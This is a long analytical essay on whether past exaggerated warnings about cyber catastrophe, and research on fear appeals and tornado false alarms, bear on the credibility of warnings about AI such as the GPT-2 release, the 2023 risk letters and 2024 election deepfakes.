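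| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Cut off Ukraine's largest mobile network, with 24 million customers | Several days |
| Stryker, March 2026 | Disrupted an American medical equipment maker's production and shipping | Weeks |

Stuxnet proved that code could wreck machinery, as the Aurora test had suggested in 2007, but it gave little support to the idea that weak states or terrorists could do the same. Lindsay notes that the Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, not counting the agencies and expertise it already had. The attackers spent years on reconnaissance and limited the damage so that the Iranians wouldn't notice. Iran had made their job easier by leaving default passwords in place.

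The attacks on Ukraine's grid that began in December 2015 showed that hackers could cause a blackout, a danger Brito and Watkins had set aside in 2011 for lack of good evidence. In 2017 Robert Knake, Richard Clarke's co-author, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the American grid seemed at least as vulnerable as others. He cited 2014 testimony by Admiral Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, that China and a few other countries could probably shut it down. But the Ukrainian blackouts were far shorter than the ones in *Cyber War*. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. A utility that relied more heavily on automation might have taken longer.

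NotPetya is the sceptics' hardest case. Russian military intelligence hid the program in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion, which is still the usual estimate, but published no method for it. The half-dozen worst-hit companies alone reported losses of more than $2 billion. Rid and Gartzke could answer that nobody is known to have died and that Russia won no concession. But Kello had said that the new weapons would do serious harm without starting a war and that governments might lose control of events, and his account fits NotPetya better than theirs does. Valeriano and Maness's count of 192 incidents ended in 2014, before the attack.

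The attack on Colonial Pipeline supports the reviewer who wanted more attention to non-state groups. A criminal gang called DarkSide locked the company's business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers in the southeastern United States then emptied petrol stations by hoarding fuel, which was a kind of panic but far from social collapse.

Colonial also paid the gang about $4.4 million, which shows that cyberattacks can coerce. The gang did the damage first and then charged to undo it, so it avoided the problem Gartzke had described, of having to reveal its method in advance. It also used a brand name, which Gartzke had said an attacker would need in order to collect. Companies will pay millions to get their files back, but a government is much less likely to give up territory to recover its own.

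Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the first large war in which one side had already shown repeatedly that it could attack infrastructure through computers. Russian hackers disabled the Viasat satellite network as the invasion began, but Ukrainian forces kept fighting. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) concludes that cyberattacks disrupted Ukraine but did not cause the total collapse some had feared, and that conventional weapons remained the main means of fighting. Russia bombed power stations when it wanted to cut off Ukrainians' electricity for long periods, which is close to what Gartzke predicted.

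Ukraine's defenders deserve some of the credit. They had years of practice and a lot of foreign help, and in April 2022 they stopped an attack on electrical substations before it caused a blackout. A less prepared country might have suffered more, so the war is weaker evidence about other countries than about Ukraine.

The 2026 war with Iran fits the same pattern. After the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors ahead of the air strikes. Outsiders could hardly separate the effects of the hacking from those of the bombs, or tell how long they lasted. A group linked to Iran claimed the attack on Stryker, which seriously harmed the company and its customers but did much less damage than the American bombing did to Iran.

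### Volt Typhoon and the 2009 grid story

In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, had entered infrastructure networks in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the hackers had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

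Volt Typhoon's intrusions closely resemble those in the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2009 story about foreign spies in the electricity grid, which Bruce Schneier had called "all hype". They make the story more believable, because they suggest that China does prepare for attacks in this way, but they aren't evidence of what happened in 2009. The February 2024 disclosure described access going back at least five years, to early 2019, which is still a decade after the article appeared. The *Journal*'s unnamed officials also described software planted in the grid, whereas Volt Typhoon relied mostly on administrative tools already installed on the victims' computers.

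Those officials may well have been right, but the government could show that only by publishing details of the software, as Marcus Sachs had wanted. The 2024 warning came much closer to meeting that standard. Named agencies signed it and described the intruders' techniques in enough detail for a utility to search its own network for them. At least one victim, the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, came forward and said the hackers had been in its network for more than 300 days.

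Volt Typhoon is good evidence of access and fairly good evidence of intent. The agencies said the hackers could move from office computers to the equipment that runs pumps and breakers, but how much they could have shut down, and for how long, is still a matter of judgement. Nobody has publicly reported any physical damage.

The episode also exposes a limit of Valeriano and Maness's work, because a count of known incidents would have shown almost nothing while the hackers were establishing their access. But it supports Gartzke's argument that hidden weapons make poor threats. The access could not frighten anyone into a concession while it was secret, and once the agencies exposed it, utilities began removing the intruders.

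### Was the United States looking the wrong way in 2016?

In the most damaging cyber operation against the United States in 2016, Russian military intelligence stole e-mails from the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, and released them during the presidential election. The operation did not attack any infrastructure. Lawson and Middleton (2019) report in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* that many people then blamed the fixation on catastrophic attacks for leaving the country unprepared.

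Lawson and Middleton studied how Americans had used the comparison with Pearl Harbor since 1991. They found that its meaning had barely changed in 25 years, that officials had done the most to spread it, and that the news media had repeated officials' claims uncritically. The claims were often vague about who would attack. Valeriano and Maness summarise an earlier version of the study, which found that only a third of the uses referred to events that had happened.

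This is good evidence that people talked about the wrong kind of attack. It is harder to establish whether the talk made the country less ready. Writing in C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, Lawson and Middleton quote James Lewis of CSIS, who said that by concentrating on infrastructure the country had built "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around", a reference to the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. But the country had defended its infrastructure poorly. Congress had refused to pass security standards for power plants and pipelines, and the attackers in the Colonial and Volt Typhoon cases later got into the kind of organisation that such a line was supposed to protect.

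Lawson and Middleton also mention that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress before the Russian operation that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. They take this as a sign that the doom scenarios were wrong. It also means that the country's most senior intelligence official did not believe them.

Valeriano and Maness think that basic precautions by the people using the party's networks could easily have prevented the thefts. They also suggest, without offering evidence, that the leaks were "possibly" the deciding factor in Donald Trump's victory. Even people who study threat inflation can slip from saying that an operation happened to guessing that it had an enormous effect.

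Lawson and Middleton's argument is about misdirected attention, which is a different problem from lost credibility. If people believed the warnings but prepared for the wrong attack, they would spend heavily on protecting power grids and neglect e-mail accounts, whereas if they had stopped believing the warnings, they would neglect the grids too. Showing a cry-wolf effect would require other evidence, such as utilities that ignored an alert because no attack had followed earlier ones.

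In September 2015 an FBI agent phoned the Democratic National Committee to warn that hackers linked to Russia had broken into its network. The technician who took the call made a brief search and did little more for months. He later said he hadn't been sure the caller was really from the FBI.

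## What studies of fear and false alarms have found

Critics of cyber-doom scenarios make two testable predictions. One is that a very frightening warning leads people to give up or avoid thinking about the threat, even if they believe the warning. The other is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard false alarms stop responding to new ones. Most of the evidence comes from health campaigns, password advice and tornado warnings rather than national security, and in those areas researchers can ask people what they did after a warning.

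### Why fear sometimes leads to denial

In the 1950s psychologists treated fear as a drive, like hunger. They thought people followed a frightening message's advice to get rid of the unpleasant feeling it caused, so more fear should produce more action. But some people respond by avoiding the subject or denying the danger, and Howard Leventhal argued in 1970 that the theory was too simple to explain these responses.

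The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why people react differently to frightening warnings. As Renaud and Dupuis (2019) describe it in *Cyber Security Fear Appeals*, people first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who think they have a workable response try to control the danger, usually by following the advice. Those who don't think so try to control their fear, and may decide that the warning is exaggerated or that nothing will help.

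Suppose a bank tells a customer that thieves have stolen her password and asks her to change it. She can do that in a minute, and it will probably work. If a defence secretary tells her that a foreign government could contaminate her city's water, she can't take any similar step. The model predicts that the second warning, even if true, will often fail with the general public, though it might work on the engineers who run the waterworks.

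### Tweets about a ten-day blackout

Sean Lawson, who had already questioned whether blackouts lead to social collapse, next looked for signs of fatalism among television viewers. In *The Cyber-Doom Effect*, Lawson, Yeo and colleagues (2016) studied reactions to *American Blackout*, a fictional documentary-style film that the National Geographic Channel broadcast in October 2013. In the film, a cyberattack cuts off electricity across the United States for ten days. Looting, riots and deaths follow within three days, and the president admits that the government can't keep society functioning. The only people prepared are a family of "preppers" with a mountain refuge full of food and weapons, and they are in an armed standoff when the power returns.

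The film gave viewers many reasons to be afraid but suggested almost nothing useful they could do. The researchers collected 16,501 tweets that used its hashtag on the first night and for about 12 hours afterwards, then randomly sampled a tenth of them. Two people read each of the 1,649 English tweets in that sample and recorded what it expressed.

| What the tweet expressed | Share of tweets |
|---|---|
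| That such an attack was likely to affect the writer | 35.8% |
| That the threat was severe | 26.3% |
| Some response to the threat | 20.1% |
| Fatalism, or a wish to avoid the subject | 16.4% |
| Any view of the writer's own ability to cope | 0.9% |

No tweet mentioned anything that individuals could do to prevent an attack. About 7.5% mentioned something to do afterwards, typically becoming a prepper. About 76% of the fatalistic tweets also expressed a sense of being at risk, compared with 29% of the others. Lawson and colleagues concluded that extreme scenarios without clear advice are counterproductive.

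Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. About 70% of the tweets were retweets, and the researchers' statistical test treated each copy as a separate person's reaction, so a joke shared a hundred times counted as a hundred reactions. The categories also overlap. One example of fatalism, "Honestly, I don't think I would survive", also describes a severe threat. The paper contains some numerical errors too. It reports that 48.8% of tweets mentioned neither severity nor personal risk, but its other percentages imply about 59%.

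A larger and cleaner set of tweets would still leave the main question open. Nobody knows what these viewers thought before the film or did a month later, and no comparison group watched a version with good advice. People who tweet during a programme aren't typical viewers, and someone who tweets a joke may still buy a torch. Lawson and colleagues suggest that the low number of tweets about the threat may mean most viewers didn't find the film believable, but people leave things out of tweets for many reasons.

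Lawson and colleagues call the work preliminary and say they can't tell whether the film succeeded without knowing what its makers wanted. They also make a much bolder claim, suggesting that doom rhetoric may help explain why Congress had done so little about cybersecurity. Business lobbying and privacy concerns are better documented reasons why cybersecurity bills failed.

### What 248 samples show

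Experiments allow researchers to measure the effect of a frightening message, which the tweets did not, because researchers decide who sees it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal with a group that saw a less frightening message or none.

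On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who had seen a fear appeal would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who had not about 58% of the time. The effect is modest, but useful to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

The meta-analysis also tested two versions of the claim that a warning needs a workable response. In the strong version, a fear appeal without one backfires, while in the weak version it only works less well than an appeal with one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support only for the weak version. They also found no sign that very frightening messages did worse than moderately frightening ones, and no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Lawson and colleagues were therefore right that advice helps, but the experiments contradict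 their view that fear without advice makes things worse.

Earlier reviews had reached different conclusions, and the average obscures differences among the studies. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured whether anyone felt afraid. Fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than an ongoing one, such as exercising. Much of this research comes from health campaigns, where the audience can usually act on the advice, whereas a speaker warning about cyberattacks on the power grid asks most listeners only to support a bill.

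Tannenbaum and colleagues didn't test any theories about the accuracy of the message or about what happens to trust when the danger doesn't appear, so their result doesn't justify exaggeration. It may even help explain why people exaggerate, since a speaker who frightens an audience gains some support immediately, while any loss of trust comes later.

Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person can do little about it. Researchers writing on the website Resilience report that doom-and-gloom messages changed neither people's beliefs about the climate nor their support for policies, and made them less willing to take action that required more effort. That looks like the backfire Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find. But Penn State's *doom and gloom climate news may scare also encourage audiences* describes one study in which people who saw threatening stories every day grew more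 confident that they could make a difference. Chris Skurka, one of the researchers, suggested that people may cope with unpleasant feelings about a huge threat by convincing themselves that they have some control over it.

### Password warnings and their side effects

Researchers have come closest to testing fear appeals in cybersecurity with password warnings, which are easy to study because the danger is familiar and people can act at once. In one experiment, Jeffrey Jenkins and colleagues warned some people about reusing passwords as they typed a new one. About 88% of them chose a unique password, compared with 4% of people who saw no warning. Anthony Vance and colleagues tested several ways of encouraging stronger passwords, including a fixed warning, but only a warning that responded to what people typed made a significant difference.

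Both results fit Witte's model, since the warnings appeared exactly when people could do something about the danger. But neither shows that people were still choosing good passwords a year later. Renaud and Dupuis reviewed security studies of this kind and found that very few researchers had followed up with participants after a significant time. Most had asked participants what they intended to do, or relied on participants' own accounts of what they had done.

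Renaud and Dupuis also doubt that failed fear appeals are harmless. They mention "Scared Straight", an American programme that took troubled teenagers into prisons for inmates to frighten them into behaving. Later studies found that it did harm. Another programme tried to put teenagers off having children by giving them a baby doll to look after. Its early evaluations were good, but a 2016 study found that participants were more likely to become pregnant. These cases are good reasons to distrust early results, but they are less useful as evidence about speeches or news stories, because a prison visit involves much more than hearing a warning.

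In *Fear might motivate secure password choices in the short term*, Dupuis, Renaud and Jennings (2022) looked for side effects of using fear. They randomly assigned 799 people, recruited online, to watch one of four short videos. One showed scenery with music, another described data breaches and how easily criminals crack short passwords, and a third explained how to make good passwords and demonstrated a password manager. The fourth combined the threat with the advice. Participants then rated their feelings on a five-point scale and answered questions about what they intended to do.

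| Feeling | Threat only, compared with scenery | Threat and advice, compared with scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | +0.31 | +0.20 |
| Hostility | +0.20 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Guilt | +0.19 | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Cheerfulness | −0.62 | −0.45 |
| Serenity | −0.73 | −0.54 |

The scenery doesn't explain these differences, because people who watched only the advice were also more cheerful and serene than people who watched either threat video. Adding advice may have softened the effect of the threat, since hostility and guilt no longer differed significantly from the scenery group's. The most noticeable change was in good mood, which fell about twice as much as fear rose.

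Dupuis and colleagues write that fear led people to create stronger passwords, but they asked only about intentions, and nobody in the experiment created one. Their published results also don't compare those intentions between the four groups. The evidence for side effects is stronger, though a bad mood a few minutes after a video isn't lasting harm. The researchers worry that unhappy people will avoid the subject in future, but testing that would require a longer study.

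### When three in four tornado warnings are false

Tornado warnings are a good natural test of the cry-wolf effect. About three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place, so researchers can compare areas with high and low rates.

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which uses data on deaths and injuries rather than answers to a questionnaire. Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as each storm's strength and how much notice people had. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning.

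For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people by telephone in counties that had had a tornado or a tornado warning, usually within the past few weeks. A county's actual false-alarm rate predicted whether people had taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter, but it did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. If people don't notice that their warnings are unusually unreliable, it is hard to see how that unreliability could have reduced their trust in forecasters. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, so the result needs some caution.

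The interviewers also asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that should never have been given, and a few of them talked about forecasters lying. This second group tended to think false alarms were more common. Trainor and colleagues can't say which belief came first, but evidently many people don't distinguish between a forecaster who was unlucky and one who was careless or dishonest.

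A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no cry-wolf effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to five years of local warnings. Neither the actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods had mostly found no effect either.

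About 30% of the people in these surveys lived in counties where every tornado warning in the five years had been false. They are the closest match to an audience that has heard only false alarms about cyber catastrophe. But they knew that tornadoes had killed people nearby, and sheltering takes only a few minutes. A power company that has to redesign its control systems has a much better reason to ignore a warning it doubts.

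Forecasters have tried to reduce false alarms anyway. The weather office in Birmingham, Alabama, cut its false alarm rate by 31% after the tornadoes of April 2011, which killed more than 250 people in the state, according to the National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011*. Forecasters across the country had also become more reluctant to issue warnings. "Our skill hasn't changed," one expert said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They had raised their warning threshold, as in Roulston and Smith's model, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less notice.

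Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, whose work Lim and colleagues summarise, found that missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and made them less willing to respond in future. Forecasters who withhold a warning to protect their reputation can therefore damage it if a tornado strikes.

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested a different remedy in 2015. Players in their experiment had to decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often players followed the advice. Giving them the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions. Results from Bolton and Katok's laboratory game also supported stating probabilities, so this is perhaps the most useful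 finding in the cry-wolf literature. But players could learn from one night to the next whether the probabilities were reliable, so the finding may be harder to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Do extinction warnings distract from other harms?

Critics of AI warnings often argue that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Lawson and Middleton similarly complain that fear of a cyber Pearl Harbor left the United States unprepared for stolen e-mails.

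*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. They then asked participants what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much each would matter.

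The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read the headlines also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the last and largest experiment, every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

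One result did point towards distraction: in the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three should look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance, and it didn't reappear in the third experiment with 4,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right that the evidence doesn't support the distraction claim, at least for people who have just read a few headlines.

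The claim could still be true of governments. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Lawson and Middleton's complaint was also mainly about institutions, so a survey of ordinary readers doesn't answer it.

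Campaigners have their own reason to focus on present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health were better subjects. This conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that present harms worry people more. But it is advice about persuasion, and the danger that moves people most may not be the largest or the best supported by evidence.

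### From cybersecurity to AI

None of these studies measured whether failed warnings about cyberattacks have made people less willing to believe warnings about AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured participants' concern about AI but not their trust in the people giving the warnings. The idea that cybersecurity's false alarms have damaged the credibility of AI warnings is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one.

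Some evidence suggests that years of cyber warnings had not made the public indifferent even to cyber threats themselves. Lawson and colleagues cite a 2015 Chapman University survey in which cyberterrorism ranked second among Americans' fears, behind government corruption. It ranked above identity theft and credit card fraud, which were far more likely to happen to them. By then Americans had been hearing about an electronic Pearl Harbor for 24 years, and they were still afraid, though they may have distrusted the officials who talked about it.

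For failed cyber warnings to make people doubt AI warnings, distrust would also have to spread from one group of speakers to another. In the Bayesian example, a listener trusts a source less after its forecast fails. Most people who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor were defence officials and contractors, whereas many who warn about AI are computer scientists. A listener who thinks of them all as "experts" might blame one group for the other's mistakes, but one who follows the subject closely might not.

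Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing one group of people cyber warnings that came to nothing and another group unrelated news, then giving both the same warning about AI. Half of each group could hear it from a defence official and half from a computer scientist. The researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each comparison group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about a third of the average in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis. Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment had about 1,200 people in each of its four groups.

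## AI warnings meet the charge of crying wolf, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory then little known outside the field, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of text, and declined to publish the full version. Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Critics of AI warnings have cited the episode ever since, along with two public letters from 2023 and many predictions about faked videos in the 2024 elections.

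### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam, but gave no probabilities or dates. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The closest thing to a date came from Alex Hern, who interviewed OpenAI's policy director Jack Clark for the *Guardian* and described the aim as preparing the world for what would be mainstream "in a year or two's time".

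The words "too dangerous to release" do not appear in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. The *Guardian* used them in its headline, preceded by "may be". A day later the *Independent* left out the "may be" in its headline, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). The Next Web complained in 2019 that most of the reporting was careful but the headlines weren't, so people who saw only the headlines probably still believed in a danger that nobody had shown. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks and wrote that OpenAI had "declared" it.

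Some computer scientists took the question more seriously. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) borrowed a term from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a fix exists. It made a case for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI was wrong.

People who worked on the release of GPT-2 later said that the decision to hold the model back was partly symbolic. They wanted researchers to get used to withholding models before one appeared that needed it. The aim was sensible, but it meant that OpenAI was taking more care than GPT-2 alone required.

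OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with one about 8% as large as the full version. In August 2019 it said that malicious use of the third size could change its plans. By November it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it published the full version. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, so holding back the full version gained little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, but nobody had found extremists using it for that purpose.

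OpenAI can't easily argue that its caution prevented the harm, because two graduate students had built and published their own copy by August. The Decoder quotes Chip Huyen, an engineer who doubted that a staged release was much use when the work was so easy to replicate.

Five years later, Clark (2024) reviewed the forecasts in *Import AI 375*. He wrote that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought OpenAI had been wrong to ask what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, because hardly anyone had that much skill. Misuse spread only once companies offered chatbots that anyone could use. The most disruptive use was low-grade writing produced for money, which wasn't on the list. He also regretted that OpenAI had tested so few of its claims. It had compared synthetic news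 articles with real ones but had run no experiment on impersonation.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", from a time when the company expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his view that the caution had nothing to do with a sudden leap, and that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. The February 2019 announcement supports his first point, since it discusses spam and fake news and never mentions a leap. His second point slightly simplifies the history, because the announcement promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and OpenAI adopted staged release in May.

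Brundage's larger complaint was that the new account set a burden of proof under which the company would act only on "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". If a danger is large and the precaution is minor, as a few months' delay was in 2019, it can be worth acting on much weaker evidence.

### Two letters in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable successor, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk signed it. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Musk announced his own AI company in July.

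The Center for AI Safety published the second letter in May. It was a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google.

Neither letter gave a probability or a date for catastrophe. This probably helped the second one attract so many names, because people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 80% could both sign it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has put it at 80%, according to Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile history of the "AI panic" by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, their median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5%. Newspaper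 readers who saw only the sentence could not tell which of these figures the experts meant.

The letters had some political effect. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. Binding rules were harder to get. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm had co-sponsored.

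People soon remembered the letters as stronger than they were. A reader commenting on Weiss-Blatt's essay recalled predictions made throughout 2023 that AI would make humanity extinct in 2024. Neither letter contains such a prediction, though somebody may have made one elsewhere.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

A deepfake is a realistic fake video, image or recording made with AI. Warnings about the effect of deepfakes on elections were much easier to test than the letters, because elections have set dates. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that AI's ability to manipulate and persuade people was "one of my areas of greatest concern", and mentioned the coming election. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and wrote that their spread "may undermine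 the legitimacy of newly elected governments".

In December 2023, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," adding that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. Etzioni was not habitually alarmist, and in 2019 MIT Technology Review had quoted him questioning "all the fanfare" over GPT-2.

Some real cases gave cause for worry. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, somebody released a fake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

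The predicted tsunami of AI election misinformation didn't come in 2024. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that spread widely during that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections, though Meta had an interest in a low figure and nobody could count what people sent each other privately. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton looked at 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half had no deceptive purpose, including some that candidates had used to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

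This was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and the forecasters made a mistake like Clark's. They were right that people could make convincing fakes and that some would use them, but they overestimated the harm. The fakes may have done less harm than expected because plenty of ordinary lies were already available to voters.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. But by 2026 several experiments had found that chatbots could shift people's opinions in conversation, which is evidence that AI can influence voters.

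### Critics who had already fought over cyber-doom

Several critics of the AI warnings had earlier criticised warnings about cyber threats. Adam Thierer wrote in 2011 that exaggerated cyber threats would make people stop listening. In 2013 he published a long article on "technopanics", by which he meant intense public and political reactions to a new technology. His examples included talk of a digital Pearl Harbor. By 2023 he was at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, and was using the same word about AI. His main fear was still that panic would lead to precautionary rules.

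CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". Its author, James Lewis, directed the CSIS commission that warned in 2008 that the United States was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace. His skepticism predates that warning, as he had argued as early as 2002 that people exaggerated cyberterrorism. He had seen from the inside how a warning turns into policy, so it is disappointing that he writes so little about AI itself. "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," he writes of those who warn of extinction, and moves on to why they might say it.

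The third critic is Tom Johansmeyer, who has also questioned the fear that hackers will cause unrest by blacking out a country. In *AI and Cyber*, written in 2025 for the British defence think tank RUSI, he argues that governments are securitizing AI too early, as they did with cyberwar. He fears that they will divert money from real problems and treat AI as something to deter, which could make a conflict escalate. People often write that AI "could" or "may" do something, and he takes this as a sign that they lack experience to go on.

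Johansmeyer is right that "could" often hides the lack of a probability, as it did in Leon Panetta's speech about derailed trains. But a writer who is unsure needs a word like that, and "will" would be worse. Johansmeyer also writes that the Center for AI Safety called the *misuse* of AI an extinction risk. The sentence it published doesn't mention misuse, and many signatories were more worried about losing control of AI.

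In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro of the Center for Data Innovation propose a general theory that fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. They base it on printed books, recorded sound and films, and in 2023 they advised governments to hold off on rules for generative AI until the panic passed. People now like all three technologies, so these cases could hardly have shown anything except fears that faded. Even in these cases, some fears were justified. Grady and Castro call musicians' fears of losing their jobs "clearly unfounded", but about 20,000 American theatre musicians lost theirs when films acquired soundtracks in the late 1920s.

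### The argument from past false alarms

By December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose was saying that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Lewis and the others go back further. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have often warned that a new technology or trend would lead to catastrophe.
2. Those warnings were false alarms.
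3. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are warnings of the same kind.
4. So they are probably false alarms too.

The second premise depends on who draws up the list. Lewis includes a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic with tens of millions of deaths, and counts it as wrong because Covid-19 killed 7 million. But that figure covers only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimates that there were about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast looks fairly accurate. Lewis also includes the famines people expected in the 1960s, which plant breeders helped to prevent. In 2013 the European Environment Agency reviewed 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment and judged only four clearly false, though it left many others undecided.

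For extinction the record could not look any other way. Nobody would be left to write down a warning that came true.

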